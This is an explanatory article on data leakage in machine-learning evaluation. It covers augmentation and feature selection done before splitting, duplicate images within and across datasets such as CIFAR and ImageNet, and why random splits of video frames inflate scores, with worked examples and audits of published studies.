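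Image augmentation raises the same problem. Developers flip, rotate, crop or recolour pictures so that a model learns to ignore such changes. If they do this before splitting, the training set can contain the mirror image of a test photograph. Apicella and colleagues describe a review of 32 papers that used neural networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The reviewers use the term "late split" for augmentation or feature selection done before the split, and they concluded that leakage of some kind may affect more than half of the papers.

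Cutting up large images has a similar effect without creating artificial data. A microscope slide can be too large for a network to process at once, so developers divide it into patches. If the patches are 256 pixels wide and a new one starts every 128 pixels, each shares half its area with the next. Adjacent patches that don't overlap still show the same tissue with the same staining, and they often share a label that a doctor gave to the whole slide.

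Cutting a sensor signal into overlapping windows before splitting the data can put the same measurements in both the training and test sets. If two-second windows start every half second, each shares three quarters of its measurements with the next. In a random 80/20 split, about 96% of test windows will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Splitting the windows by time helps, but those next to the dividing line still share measurements with windows on the other side. Developers can avoid this by splitting the recording first, then making windows from each part separately.

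Errors in the order of steps also appear in published code. Apicella and colleagues cite an automated search of 100,000 public programs that detected leakage in about 30%. They caution that the search could not account for each program's purpose, so some of the flagged programs may be legitimate.

### An audit of Parkinson's disease models

In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) used three public Parkinson's disease datasets to measure separately the effects of splitting by record instead of by person (a record-level split) and of selecting features too early. Their main model was an elastic net, a linear model with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients and can set some to zero. They always standardised features and tuned the penalty using only the training data, so neither step contributed to the differences below.

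| Dataset | People | Items | Error tested | Score with the error | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 24 patients, 8 healthy | 195 recordings | Record-level split | AUC 0.892 | AUC 0.693 |
| Home monitoring | 42 patients | 5,875 recordings | Record-level split | $R^2$ 0.105 | $R^2$ −0.037 |
| Blood | 40 patients, 19 healthy | 59 samples | Selection of 50 features before the split | AUC 0.998 | AUC 0.711 |

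For the voice data, the paper's abstract gives a smaller drop, from 0.892 to 0.780, but that comparison changed more than the grouping. The record-level version used random 70/30 splits, while the version that kept each person's recordings together used five folds and gave extra weight to errors on the rarer class. In the table's controlled comparison, both versions used weighting and five folds, repeated ten times. The difference was 0.200 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.330).

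The 0.780 also came from only one division of the people into folds. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling the rows does not change how scikit-learn's `GroupKFold` assigns people to folds, so ten repeats all produced the same division. They switched to a different splitter to get ten different divisions.

Even the controlled difference may not come entirely from the model recognising familiar voices. With record-level folds, the model learns from recordings of nearly all eight healthy people. When the folds keep each person's recordings together, it learns from only six or seven healthy people, and having so few healthy voices could lower the score by itself.

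In the home-monitoring data, the model predicted a patient's score on a symptom-severity scale. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a model explains, so always predicting the average gives 0 and doing worse gives a negative value. The model looked weakly useful under the record-level split, but for patients with no recordings in the training set, it did no better than always predicting the average. Datta and Miranda Soberanis believe that the model had mostly learned who each patient was, since it relied heavily on age, which differs between people but hardly changes across one person's recordings. This is plausible, but they observed the reliance on age in the model trained with each person's recordings kept on one side of the split, and they leave a direct test of age for later work.

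They also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to check whether a more flexible model would recover the lost performance. With each person's records kept together, the forest reached an AUC of 0.829 on the voice data and an $R^2$ of −0.483 on the monitoring data. They conclude that the evaluation caused the gap, not the simplicity of the linear model. They report no record-level score for the forest on either dataset, so it is unknown how much record-level splitting would inflate its performance. The inflation could well be larger than for the linear model, because a forest can memorise individual people more easily.

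The blood data isolate the effect of feature selection, because each person gave one sample and a record-level split therefore cannot put the same person in both training and test sets. Datta and Miranda Soberanis ranked 22,277 measures of gene activity by how strongly they differed between patients and healthy people, and kept the top 50. They ranked them either over all 59 samples or within each training fold. Ranking over all samples raised the random forest's score from a moderate 0.747 to a nearly perfect 0.963. With 1,000 features instead of 50, both models' scores were inflated by about 0.2, but the confidence intervals for those differences just include zero.

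They also tried keeping the features with the highest variance, which doesn't involve the labels, and saw no inflation. With 50 features, the AUC was 0.502 when they selected over all samples and 0.518 when they selected within folds. They conclude that only selection by label leaks, but the result can't support that, because both scores are at chance. With 1,000 features, the penalty had set every coefficient to zero, so the model gave everyone the same prediction, and no choice of features could have changed its score. The random forest did work with 1,000 high-variance features, reaching 0.844 when they selected within folds. Scoring that forest after selection over all samples would have been informative, but they don't report that score. Moscovich and Rosset's results suggest that such a test might find a bias in a dataset with so few samples (59) and so many features (22,277).

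Doing the pre-processing steps in the correct order does not fix problems with how people were recruited. Codes in the file names divide the blood samples into two groups, one with 18 patients and 18 healthy people and the other with 22 patients and one healthy person. Among patients alone, gene activity predicted the group with an AUC of 0.906, so a model could score well on diagnosis partly by recognising the group. In the balanced group, a random forest still reached an AUC of 0.838 for diagnosis, but with only 36 people the confidence interval runs from 0.626 to 1.

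### The correct order of operations

Both mechanisms have the same remedy, which is to split first. Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of course notes, gives the rule that every part of the method that uses the data must itself go through cross-validation. In practice:

1. Decide what the score should show, and from that which items must stay together, such as all patches of a slide or all recordings of a patient.
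2. Split the original items on that basis, before augmenting, oversampling or cutting anything.
3. Using the training items alone, compute the scaling constants, fill-in values and principal components, select features, and create any augmented or synthetic items.
4. Apply the stored constants and the chosen feature list to the test items. Cut them into patches or windows if the model needs that, but do not oversample them.
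5. Train the model and score it on the test items.

In cross-validation, steps 3 to 5 are repeated for every fold. Libraries such as scikit-learn offer a pipeline, an object that bundles the processing steps with the model and refits them together on each training set. This prevents leakage only from the steps inside the pipeline. If someone has already saved rotated copies of every picture to disk, the pipeline will treat them as separate pictures. Moscovich and Rosset note that data have often been processed before a developer receives them.

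Choosing settings requires nested cross-validation, so that the folds used to choose a setting are not also used to evaluate it. The developer sets aside one outer fold and divides the remaining data into inner folds. They score each candidate setting by cross-validation on the inner folds, repeating step 3 each time. They then retrain with the best setting on all the data outside the outer fold and score the result on that fold. They repeat this for every outer fold and average the outer scores to get the estimate. The inner folds must keep the same items together as the outer folds, or the search will favour settings that help the model memorise.

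Different outer folds may select different settings, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including tuning, rather than any one model. To get a model to use, the developer can run ordinary cross-validation once more on all the data, pick the best setting and retrain. Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 100 candidate settings, the developer must train 5,010 models before the final cross-validation and retraining.

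Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, tested whether nested cross-validation is worth the extra computation. Half of each of 32 radiomics datasets was used to tune models and estimate their performance, and the other half to check the estimate. When the same five-fold cross-validation both chose the settings and supplied the score, it gave an average AUC of 0.754, but the chosen models reached only 0.662 on the other half. Nested cross-validation estimated 0.662, and its models also reached 0.662. On 110 datasets from other fields, most with many more items than features, ordinary cross-validation overstated the AUC by only about 0.008. Setting aside 30% of the data as a single test set also removed the bias in radiomics and took far less computation, but its estimates varied more from one split to the next.

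## How do copies of the same item end up in both sets?

Splitting before pre-processing only helps if the items are already distinct. Many public datasets contain several versions of the same photograph, scan or record, often with nothing in the files to show that they are related. A random split can put these versions in both sets. If 80% of the items go into training, a test item with one copy elsewhere in the dataset has about an 80% chance of having that copy in the training set. With three copies elsewhere, the chance that at least one is in the training set is above 99%.

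### Scraping and re-uploading

Most large image collections come from the web, where the same picture can appear at many addresses. A program that gathers pictures by search term will download a picture twice if two terms lead to it or two sites host it. If both sites host the same file, the copies are exact. Often, though, one site has shrunk the picture, compressed it again or added a watermark, so the copies are near-duplicates.

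In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) describe finding both exact copies and near-duplicates while collecting photographs of data-centre hardware. They downloaded 1.45 million images, and removing files with identical contents left 682,000. They then added about 80,000 images from older public collections and grouped near-duplicates together, which gave 389,000 groups. Most groups contained a single image, but the largest contained 943. If they had split the images at random, 75% of test images would have had a near-duplicate in the training set.

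Saving a file again can also change its bytes without changing its content, so comparing file hashes can miss exact duplicates. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) audited infant sound recordings and found 13 pairs of clips across the training and test sets with the same waveform but different file hashes.

### Collections that contain one another

Medical images spread mainly because people share and repackage them. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts and colleagues (2020) reviewed models that detect COVID-19 in chest scans. Many public repositories let anyone upload images, so the same scan was likely to be in several of them. Others combined such collections and redistributed them under new names as what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets".

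Data that come straight from a hospital can overlap with public data too. *Analysis of Chest X-ray for COVID-19 Diagnosis as a Use Case* reports that some of the X-rays it received over a secure connection were also in COVIDx, a public dataset. One of the participating hospitals had already shared its images in another public collection.

When people merge collections without altering the files, the copies are exact. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* that 82.9% of SARTAJ, a popular collection of brain-tumour scans, is also in another collection, Nickparvar. Nearly all of those copies are identical byte for byte. Nickparvar's documentation lists SARTAJ as one of its three sources, yet researchers have used the two as separate datasets. If they train on Nickparvar and report a score on SARTAJ as external validation, about four in five of the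 "external" images are also in the collection they trained on. Removing the overlap leaves 559 of SARTAJ's 3,264 images.

Nickparvar's own split has no byte-identical copies, but 460 of its 1,600 test images have a near-duplicate in training. In SARTAJ's split, 22% of test images are byte-identical to a training image, and 66% have at least a near-duplicate in training.

Records can be copied from one dataset to another along with their labels. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examines models trained on human ratings to score image captions, and reports that the training set of one dataset, Spica, contains 68.4% of the test samples of another, Polaris. For 96.7% of the copied image-caption pairs, the average human rating is identical in both datasets, so a model trained on Spica has already been trained on the correct ratings for most of the Polaris test set.

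A careful split within one dataset can't prevent overlap with another dataset. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines WSI-VQA, a set of questions about tissue slides that keeps each patient on one side of the split. But all of WSI-VQA's test patients appear in the training set of a different benchmark, WSI-Bench, which draws on the same public cancer archive. A model trained on WSI-Bench and tested on WSI-VQA is therefore tested on patients from its training data.

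### Augmented copies shipped as originals

Some publishers enlarge a dataset by augmentation before releasing it. In *Lung and Colon Cancer Histopathological Image Dataset (LC25000)*, Borkowski, Bui and colleagues (2019) took 250 photographs of each of five kinds of tissue and used random rotations and flips to turn these 1,250 photographs into 25,000 images, an average of 20 near-duplicate versions of each. The paper describes this procedure, but the download contains only five folders of 5,000 images each.

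*Convolution Neural Networks for diagnosing colon and lung cancer histopathological images* (2020) notes that its images were augmented, but still splits them at random, with 4,500 images per class for training and 500 for testing. Each photograph has 20 versions, so a test image has no other version in the training set only if the remaining 19 are all in the test set too, which almost never happens. The test therefore measures how well a network recognises tissue photographs it has already learned from at other angles.

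Lobandi and colleagues found the same practice when they audited nine public collections of electronic-waste images. Of 87,830 images, 42% were exact or augmented copies of others in the same collection. In the largest collection, of laptop parts, the figure was 25,480 out of 29,120, which works out at eight versions of each photograph. Most of these copies are near rather than exact, because removing identical files from all nine collections eliminates only about 8,100 images. (Copies can make up an even larger share of satellite tiles, as one mapping dataset in *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) shows.)

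Gerz (2025), in *Towards Reliable Data Augmentation in Machine Learning*, augmented pictures of tomato diseases and rice pests before splitting them into training and test sets, which inflated a standard score for object detection by up to 66 percentage points. A developer who downloads an augmented dataset and splits it at random makes the same mistake, possibly without knowing it.

### The CIFAR test sets

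CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, are two of the most widely used benchmarks in image recognition. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels. Both come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures gathered automatically by entering about 75,000 terms into image search engines. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019), an early audit, measured how many test images had copies in the training set.

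Barz and Denzler trained a small neural network on the training images and used its internal features as embeddings. They varied the pictures during training so that shifts and colour changes would have little effect on the embeddings. For each test image, they found the training image with the closest embedding. A cut-off on distance would have flagged too many false matches, so one person inspected the pairs by eye, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 consecutive pairs of clearly different images. This person sorted the pairs into exact duplicates, near-duplicates (the same camera shot, processed differently), very similar images (different shots that are hard to tell apart at first glance) and different images. Barz and Denzler counted the first three groups as duplicates.

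By this count, 286 test images in CIFAR-10 (2.9%) and 891 in CIFAR-100 (8.9%) had a copy in the training set. The paper's headline figures of 3.3% and 10% also include copies within the test set. Most of the copies were near-duplicates, and CIFAR-10 had no exact ones, so a search for identical pixels would have found none there. Barz and Denzler suspect that CIFAR-100 has more copies because its classes are narrower, and the web has fewer distinct pictures of maple trees, for example, than of birds.

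ResNet-110, a standard network, made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images that had a copy in the training set, while its error rate on the whole test set was 5.3%. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on such images and 26.1% overall.

Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates in the test sets with new pictures from Tiny Images and released the results as ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100, leaving the training sets unchanged. Across six networks, the error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The abstract describes a 9% to 14% drop in accuracy, but these figures are relative increases in error. For example, the best network on CIFAR-100 went from 17.05% error to 19.38%, which is 14% more errors but only 2.3 points less accuracy. The ranking of the six networks did not change on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, two networks that had differed by only 0.01 points,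 or one test image, swapped places.

The replacement images seem to be harder than the rest, so part of the rise in error probably has nothing to do with leakage. ResNet-110 made 51 more errors on ciFAIR-10 than on CIFAR-10, and all the extra errors must be on the 325 or so new images. It therefore got at least 15% of the new images wrong, compared with about 5% of the images that stayed. If Barz and Denzler had deleted the test images that had copies in the training set instead of replacing them, ResNet-110's error would have risen from 5.3% to 5.4% on CIFAR-10, rather than to 5.8%, and from 26.1% to 28.3% on CIFAR-100, rather than to 29.2%.

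The cleaned sets still contain some duplicates. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Watertight Data Splits* (2025) lists about 190 more test images in ciFAIR-10 that have copies in the training set, and about 30 in ciFAIR-100. Any such count depends on how similar two images must be to be considered duplicates. Recht and colleagues, who built a new CIFAR-10 test set in 2018, put the share of duplicates in the old one at 8%.

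The CIFAR study prompted a similar clean-up of Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small pictures of clothes. *Training on test data* (2019) found that removing the 5.98% of test images that closely resembled training images lowered a random forest's accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.0%.

### Overlap with pre-training collections

Barz and Denzler looked for copies between the training and test sets of one dataset. Many image models are now pre-trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, where most benchmarks can also be found. Ramos and colleagues therefore searched seven well-known datasets, covering 20 splits, for copies both within and between them.

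Leakage can be classified by modality, coverage and degree. Modality is what leaks, either the image alone or the image with its label or caption (full leakage). Coverage is whether the training and test images belong to the same dataset (intra-dataset) or to different ones. Degree is whether the images are identical (hard leakage) or nearly identical (soft leakage). CIFAR's near-duplicates with matching labels, for instance, are full, intra-dataset, soft leakage.

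To find copies, Ramos and colleagues computed an embedding of each image with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and looked up the closest training image for each test image. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They counted a similarity of at least 0.98 as hard leakage and one between 0.95 and 0.98 as soft leakage.

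They chose these thresholds to avoid false alarms, which meant missing many copies. In a trial with 5,000 photographs that they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered, the search found only 16% of the altered copies at the 0.95 threshold. Some of the alterations were drastic, such as inverted colours, so the search probably does better on ordinary resized copies. Still, the counts are best read as minimums. Many of the soft matches are different pictures of the same person or object in another pose, much like two frames of a video, rather than processed copies.

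Training and test images overlapped in every dataset that had both. In ImageNet, 1.58% of validation images had an identical match in training and another 1.78% had a near-identical one. Between datasets, the largest overlaps were with LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images that developers use for pre-training. Identical matches with LAION made up at most about 3% of a benchmark's images, while near-identical ones reached 7.91%. The two kinds of match totaled 10.67% for OpenImages, 4.64% for ImageNet and 1.81% for Flickr30k.

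Overlap between datasets is harder to handle, because whoever runs the benchmark usually didn't choose the pre-training data and often can't inspect them. Splitting the benchmark differently doesn't help if the pre-training data contain both halves. Comparisons between models are also less reliable, since two models pre-trained on different collections may have seen different parts of the test set. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier checks by model developers that found overlaps of less than 1% for a collection from Instagram, 1% to 5% for LAION, and up to 21.5% for CLIP's training data. The developers often concluded that the overlap had minimal effect on their scores.

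Ramos and colleagues are more worried. They tested OpenCLIP, a model pre-trained on LAION, on ImageNet's validation images without training it on ImageNet. It correctly labelled 67.7% of the 2,281 images that had a match in LAION, compared with 54.8% of a random sample of the same size. They take this as a strong sign that the model benefited from training on those images. That may be right, but images that many websites copy could also be easier to label because they are clearer or more typical than others. Only testing a model pre-trained without them could settle this. Either way, leaving out the matched images lowered the overall score only slightly, from 54.2% to 53.5%.

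### Copies with conflicting labels

A training copy of a test image helps a model on the test only if both have the same label. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) found 797 ImageNet validation images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set, and in every case the two labels differed. They infer that ImageNet's makers removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. A picture that came up in searches for two dog breeds could therefore stay in the dataset under both labels.

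Near-duplicates escaped the check within classes, so most of them do have matching labels. The contrast is plain in the results of Ramos and colleagues for ResNet-50, another standard network, once their near-identical matches are separated from the identical ones:

| Match in ImageNet's training set | Label there | Validation images | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same | 11 | 100% |
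| Identical | Different | 778 | 29% |
| Near-identical | Same | 801 | 96% |
| Near-identical | Different | 90 | 47% |
| All validation images | | 50,000 | 80% |

Ramos and colleagues conclude that the network memorised the training labels, but this explains only part of the low scores. When Vasudevan and colleagues removed the exact copies from the training set and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on the 797 images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, still far below its overall accuracy of 76.0%, which did not change. Many of these images are ambiguous. Where Vasudevan and colleagues had lists of all acceptable labels, two thirds of the conflicting training labels were also correct.

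Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, kept the models unchanged and removed the copied images from the validation set. The accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. A version of OpenCLIP that had not been trained on ImageNet's labels also improved, from 84.61% to 85.27%, which again suggests that these images are hard to label whether or not a model has memorised anything. Removing near-duplicates instead changed neither score by more than 0.03 points.

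Smaller datasets also contain duplicates with conflicting labels, such as the identical appliance records in the UCR archive. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) audited AQUA20, a set of underwater photographs, and found 23 clusters of duplicates filed under more than one category. In five pairs, one copy was in the training set and the other was in the test set with a different label.

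Matching labels on near-duplicates can also mislead if they share the same mistake. Lobandi and colleagues used a model to label their training images. The test images had labels from both that model and human annotators. After they added near-duplicates of 37% of the test images to the training set, accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points against the human labels but by 3.0 points against the model's labels. The labelling model gave each group of near-duplicates the same label, so a network that has memorised one copy repeats that label for the others, even when it is wrong.

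## Why does a random split of video frames leak?

A video camera naturally produces near-duplicate frames. At 30 frames per second, a person walking at normal speed moves less than five centimetres between one frame and the next. If the camera is fixed, the street behind them, the light and the lens all stay the same. Glazner, Tsfaty and colleagues (2025), in *Find the Leak, Fix the Split*, describe such frames as showing the same objects in slightly different positions or rotations against the same background.

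Consecutive video frames can be very similar even when the camera is moving. VisDrone is a widely used dataset of drone footage over cities for training models to find cars and people from the air. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) points out that VisDrone's consecutive frames often show the same place from nearly the same viewpoint in the same light. If a random split puts such frames in both the training and validation sets, a model can do well on the validation set by memorising the background, which won't help it over a different city.

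Neighbouring frames also usually share their labels, unless an event starts or ends between them. Annotators often label a whole clip once and apply that label to every frame. Where they draw boxes around objects frame by frame, the boxes shift by only a few pixels from one frame to the next. Leaked frames can therefore inflate a test score more than ImageNet's identical pictures, whose labels conflicted, because a label memorised from a training frame is more likely to be correct for its neighbour in the test set.

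### The chance of a neighbour in training

Suppose software assigns each frame to the test set with probability $q$, independently of all other frames. A test frame in the middle of a clip has two adjacent frames, and the chance that both are also in the test set is $q \times q$. The chance that at least one is in training is therefore

$$1 - q^2$$

This chance is 91% for a 70/30 split, 96% for 80/20 and 99% for 90/10. The first and last frames of a clip have only one neighbour, so for them it is $1-q$. Most software fixes the number of test frames in advance instead of deciding frame by frame, but with thousands of frames the difference is negligible.

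The few test frames without an adjacent training frame usually have one slightly further away. The chance that a test frame has no training frame within $k$ frames on either side is $q^{2k}$, or 0.16% for an 80/20 split and $k = 2$. On average, the nearest training frame is $1/(1-q^2)$ frames away. For an 80/20 split, that is 1.04 frames, or about 35 milliseconds of video.

Collecting more video doesn't change these percentages, and using a larger share of it for training makes them worse. A ten-second clip is also very unlikely to stay on one side of the split by chance, since the probability that all 300 of its frames go into training in an 80/20 split is about 1 in $10^{29}$. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* caused leakage this way by pooling the images from all vehicles and splitting them 70/30 at random.

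### A hundred clips labelled by coin toss

A neighbouring frame helps some models more than others, and it helps a nearest-neighbour classifier the most. We can work out the earlier coin-toss example for this classifier using 100 clips of 300 frames each, where one toss per clip decides the label of all its frames.

A random 80/20 split gives 24,000 training frames and 6,000 test frames. About 5,760 of the test frames are adjacent to a training frame, and all but about ten are within two frames of one. The classifier therefore scores close to 100%, unless some clips look almost alike.

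If we hold out 20 whole clips instead, the numbers of training and test frames stay the same, but each test frame now gets its label from an unrelated clip, so the expected accuracy is 50%. A single run can score well above or below that, because the frames of one clip tend to match the same training clip and are then all right or all wrong together. In the extreme case, the score is like the result of 20 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A score of 65% would then be unremarkable, but treating the 6,000 frames as independent would put it 23 standard deviations above chance.

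Researchers have done much the same with real EEG recordings (electrical activity measured from the scalp), which drift slowly over time. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) describes recordings made from watermelons, which have no brain activity to decode. The researchers labeled the recordings according to the designs of several typical experiments. Standard methods could recover the labels as long as parts of the same continuous stretch, all with one label, were in both the training and test sets.

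*Training on the test set?* (2018) found this problem in a study that claimed to recognise what kind of picture a person was looking at from their brain signals. The volunteers had seen the pictures in blocks, and each block had trials in both the training and test sets. When the critics put each block entirely in one set or the other, accuracy fell to chance. It was nearly perfect when the labels varied from block to block but were unrelated to the pictures. The original researchers replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) that their data were only minimally affected. When they repeated one of the critics' experiments with deliberately wrong block labels, accuracy was at most 9 percentage points above chance, whereas the critics had reported over 53% accuracy. The two teams therefore disagree about how strongly such recordings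 drift, and without drift, having trials from the same block in both sets would help a model little.

### How many independent frames a test set holds

Holding out whole clips removes the neighbours from training, but it does not make the test frames independent of one another. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with a quantity called the design effect. Let a test set have $n$ frames in clips of $m$ frames each, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the model's losses on two frames of the same clip. The effective sample size is

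$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator comes from the variance of a clip's average loss. If a single frame's loss has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $m$ independent frames has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Correlation adds a term for every pair of frames, which multiplies this variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. A clip therefore counts as $m$ independent frames when $\rho$ is 0 and as a single frame when $\rho$ is 1.

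A test set of thirty 300-frame clips has 9,000 frames. With $\rho = 0.9$, the denominator is 270.1, so the test set is equivalent to about 33 independent frames. If a model gets 90% of the frames right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for 9,000 independent frames. The result depends on $\rho$, which varies with the model and the task. At $\rho = 0.5$, the same frames are equivalent to about 60 independent ones, and at $\rho = 0.1$, to about 291.

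Resampling whole videos avoids the need to estimate $\rho$. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of violence detection in video, does this for all its comparisons. It calls pooling frames from different videos a form of pseudo-replication, the statistical error of counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of several things.

A training set of video frames also holds less variety than its frame count suggests. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy*, Regmi and Jha (2026) used images from a swallowed camera that takes tens of thousands of pictures as it passes through the gut. They trained 19 networks on 2,010 frames from at most four videos per class, and then on the same number of frames from at most eight. With more videos, 17 of the 19 networks improved, even though only five of the eleven classes had more than four videos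 to draw on. One network, MaxViT, went from 0.245 to 0.311 on a correlation scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores varied by 0.05 or more between repeated runs, so a gain of that size in any one network could be noise, but 17 of 19 networks are unlikely to improve by luck.

### Keeping one frame per second

Developers often thin out a video before splitting it, for example by keeping one frame per second. This removes the closest near-duplicates. A car on a motorway travels nearly 30 metres in a second, so the view from it can change a lot between two kept frames. Thinning also saves annotators from labelling the same scene 30 times.

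Keeping only one frame per second does not change the chance that a test frame has a neighbour in training. The formula $1-q^2$, where $q$ is the fraction of frames in the test set, applies to the frames that remain. In an 80/20 split, 96% of the kept test frames still have the frame from one second earlier or later in training. Whether neighbouring frames are near-duplicates depends on what the camera was filming and how far apart the kept frames are. Sarkar and colleagues kept every fifth frame of their handshape clips, but a slowly rotating hand changes little over five frames.

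Thinning also loses little information if $\rho$ is high. Keeping one frame per second from the 30 clips above leaves 300 frames, ten per clip. With $\rho = 0.9$, these carry about as much information as 33 independent frames, the same as the original 9,000.

Glazner and colleagues sampled UCF101, a collection of short clips of people doing 101 kinds of action, at one frame per second to avoid nearly identical consecutive frames. They then computed embeddings of the frames and grouped similar ones automatically, without using information about which video each came from. With the best embedding, the groups largely matched the videos. The agreement was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.80 on a stricter measure that corrects for chance. Frames a second apart were evidently still much more similar to each other than to frames from most other videos, and a classifier can use that similarity too.

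Another option is to put one stretch of each scene in training and another in the test set, so that few test frames have an adjacent training frame. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, compared this with other splits on 23 scenes from the animated film *Sintel*. The networks had to separate each image into surface colours and the light falling on them. On a decibel scale where higher is better, the score for surface colour was 17.65 with a random frame split, 17.28 when only time separated the two sets, and 16.16 when whole scenes were held out. Separating the sets in time lowered the score by only a quarter as much as holding out whole scenes, because the characters, materials and lighting persist through a scene. Some of the remaining difference may have another cause, since a test set of about five scenes can easily be harder than average.

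### A video-quality model

In 2019 Domonkos Varga, who later criticised the drone gesture study, published a model that predicts how viewers rate the technical quality of a video. Varga tested it on KoNViD-1k, a set of 1,200 videos rated by viewers. The model's rank correlation with the viewers, which is 1 when both put the videos in the same order, was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best earlier method. Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe rebuilt the model and got 0.69, as they reported in *Comment on "No-Reference Video Quality Assessment"* (2020).

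In the first of the model's two stages, a network already trained on photographs learned to sort single frames into five quality bands, with each frame labeled by its video's band. Varga picked 960 videos for this stage, drew a fifth of their frames at random, pooled them, and split them at random into training and validation sets. A video of 240 frames contributed 48, of which about 36 probably went into training and 12 into validation. In the second stage, the network converted each frame into a list of features, and a simpler model predicted the video's rating from the average of those features.

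Varga reported a validation accuracy above 95% for the first stage. Götz-Hahn and colleagues found this implausible, because two videos with almost the same rating can fall into different bands, and even a person would struggle to tell which band each belongs in. When they kept all frames from each video in the same set, the network put 46.5% of test cases in the right band. Always guessing the most common band would have scored 41.1%.

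They found the random frame split in an early version of Varga's public code, which Varga corrected after someone reported it. They inferred a second leak from the paper's description. The second stage seems to have divided all 1,200 videos afresh, so about 80% of the videos in each test set had already been used to train the network, along with their ratings. To see what each leak contributed, Götz-Hahn and colleagues ran all four combinations:

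| Split of frames in the first stage | Test videos | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random by frame | Mostly used in the first stage | 0.84 |
| By video | Mostly used in the first stage | 0.74 |
| Random by frame | New | 0.69 |
| By video | New | 0.69 |

The random frame split directly affected the validation accuracy, which developers use to decide when to stop training. Validation accuracy normally starts to fall when a network is memorising its training videos, but here the validation frames came from those same videos, so it did not fall. The network therefore probably memorised far more, which helped only when the test set contained the same videos. That would explain why the random frame split added 0.10 to the final score in the first two rows and nothing in the last two, where the test videos were new.

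A leaky validation set doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. Regmi and Jha tried both kinds of validation on the capsule images. On test frames from videos outside the training data, 13 of the 19 networks scored higher after validation on random frames than on separate videos. The separate videos had to come out of the training set, which had only 19 videos, and five of the eleven classes had too few videos to appear in validation. Using random frames left more variety to train on, but made the validation score a poor measure of performance on new videos.

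### Gestures filmed from a drone

The rescue-gesture system with accuracy above 99% is a less certain case because nobody has rerun it. Varga relies on the published description, the learning curves and the table of confusions between gestures. The description shows that all six people were in both sets. The developers did not state explicitly how they handled frames, but Varga thinks they most plausibly pooled all the frames before splitting them 90/10. If so, 99% of test frames had an adjacent frame in the training set.

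The system reduces each frame to the positions of 18 body joints, which a small network then assigns to one of ten gestures, so the background and the light could not have leaked directly. But posture barely changes from one frame to the next, and a person's body proportions do not change at all. Varga notes that the confusion matrix is almost free of errors, even though people filmed while gesturing always pass through ambiguous poses. An arm halfway up is hard to classify unless the training set contains the previous frame with its label.

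Some of the other evidence is weaker. Test accuracy was slightly above training accuracy, which Varga treats as a sign of leakage. But common training software averages training accuracy over a whole pass through the data, while the network is still improving, and measures test accuracy at the end of the pass. Early in training, test accuracy can therefore be higher even with a clean split. Varga also showed the curves to three language models, and all three suspected leakage, but the prompt had asked whether the curves showed signs of it.

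*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), a follow-up on the same gesture study, includes a language model's critique that lists neighbouring frames as a problem separate from shared people. Two of the gestures involve waving, so one recording holds many nearly identical poses. Keeping each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set would prevent those poses from being split between the two, but the same people could still appear in both sets through other recordings. How much each problem contributed to the 99% is unknown.

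### Driving images with leakage added in steps

In *D-LeDe*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of gradually adding leakage to a clean split. They used Cirrus, a set of 6,285 images from seven drives in different parts of Silicon Valley. They put five drives in the training set and the other two, with 1,790 images, in the test set, then trained YOLOv7, a model that draws boxes around cars, people and other objects. Next, they replaced some of the training images with an equal number of copies of test images, chosen as a random 10% of the test set, and retrained the model. They repeated this in steps of 10%, up to 100%, with ten random repeats at each level.

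The measure was mean average precision, which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its boxes are right, and has a maximum of 1:

| Test images copied into training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.486 |
| 10% | 0.595 |
| 50% | 0.760 |
| 100% | 0.835 |

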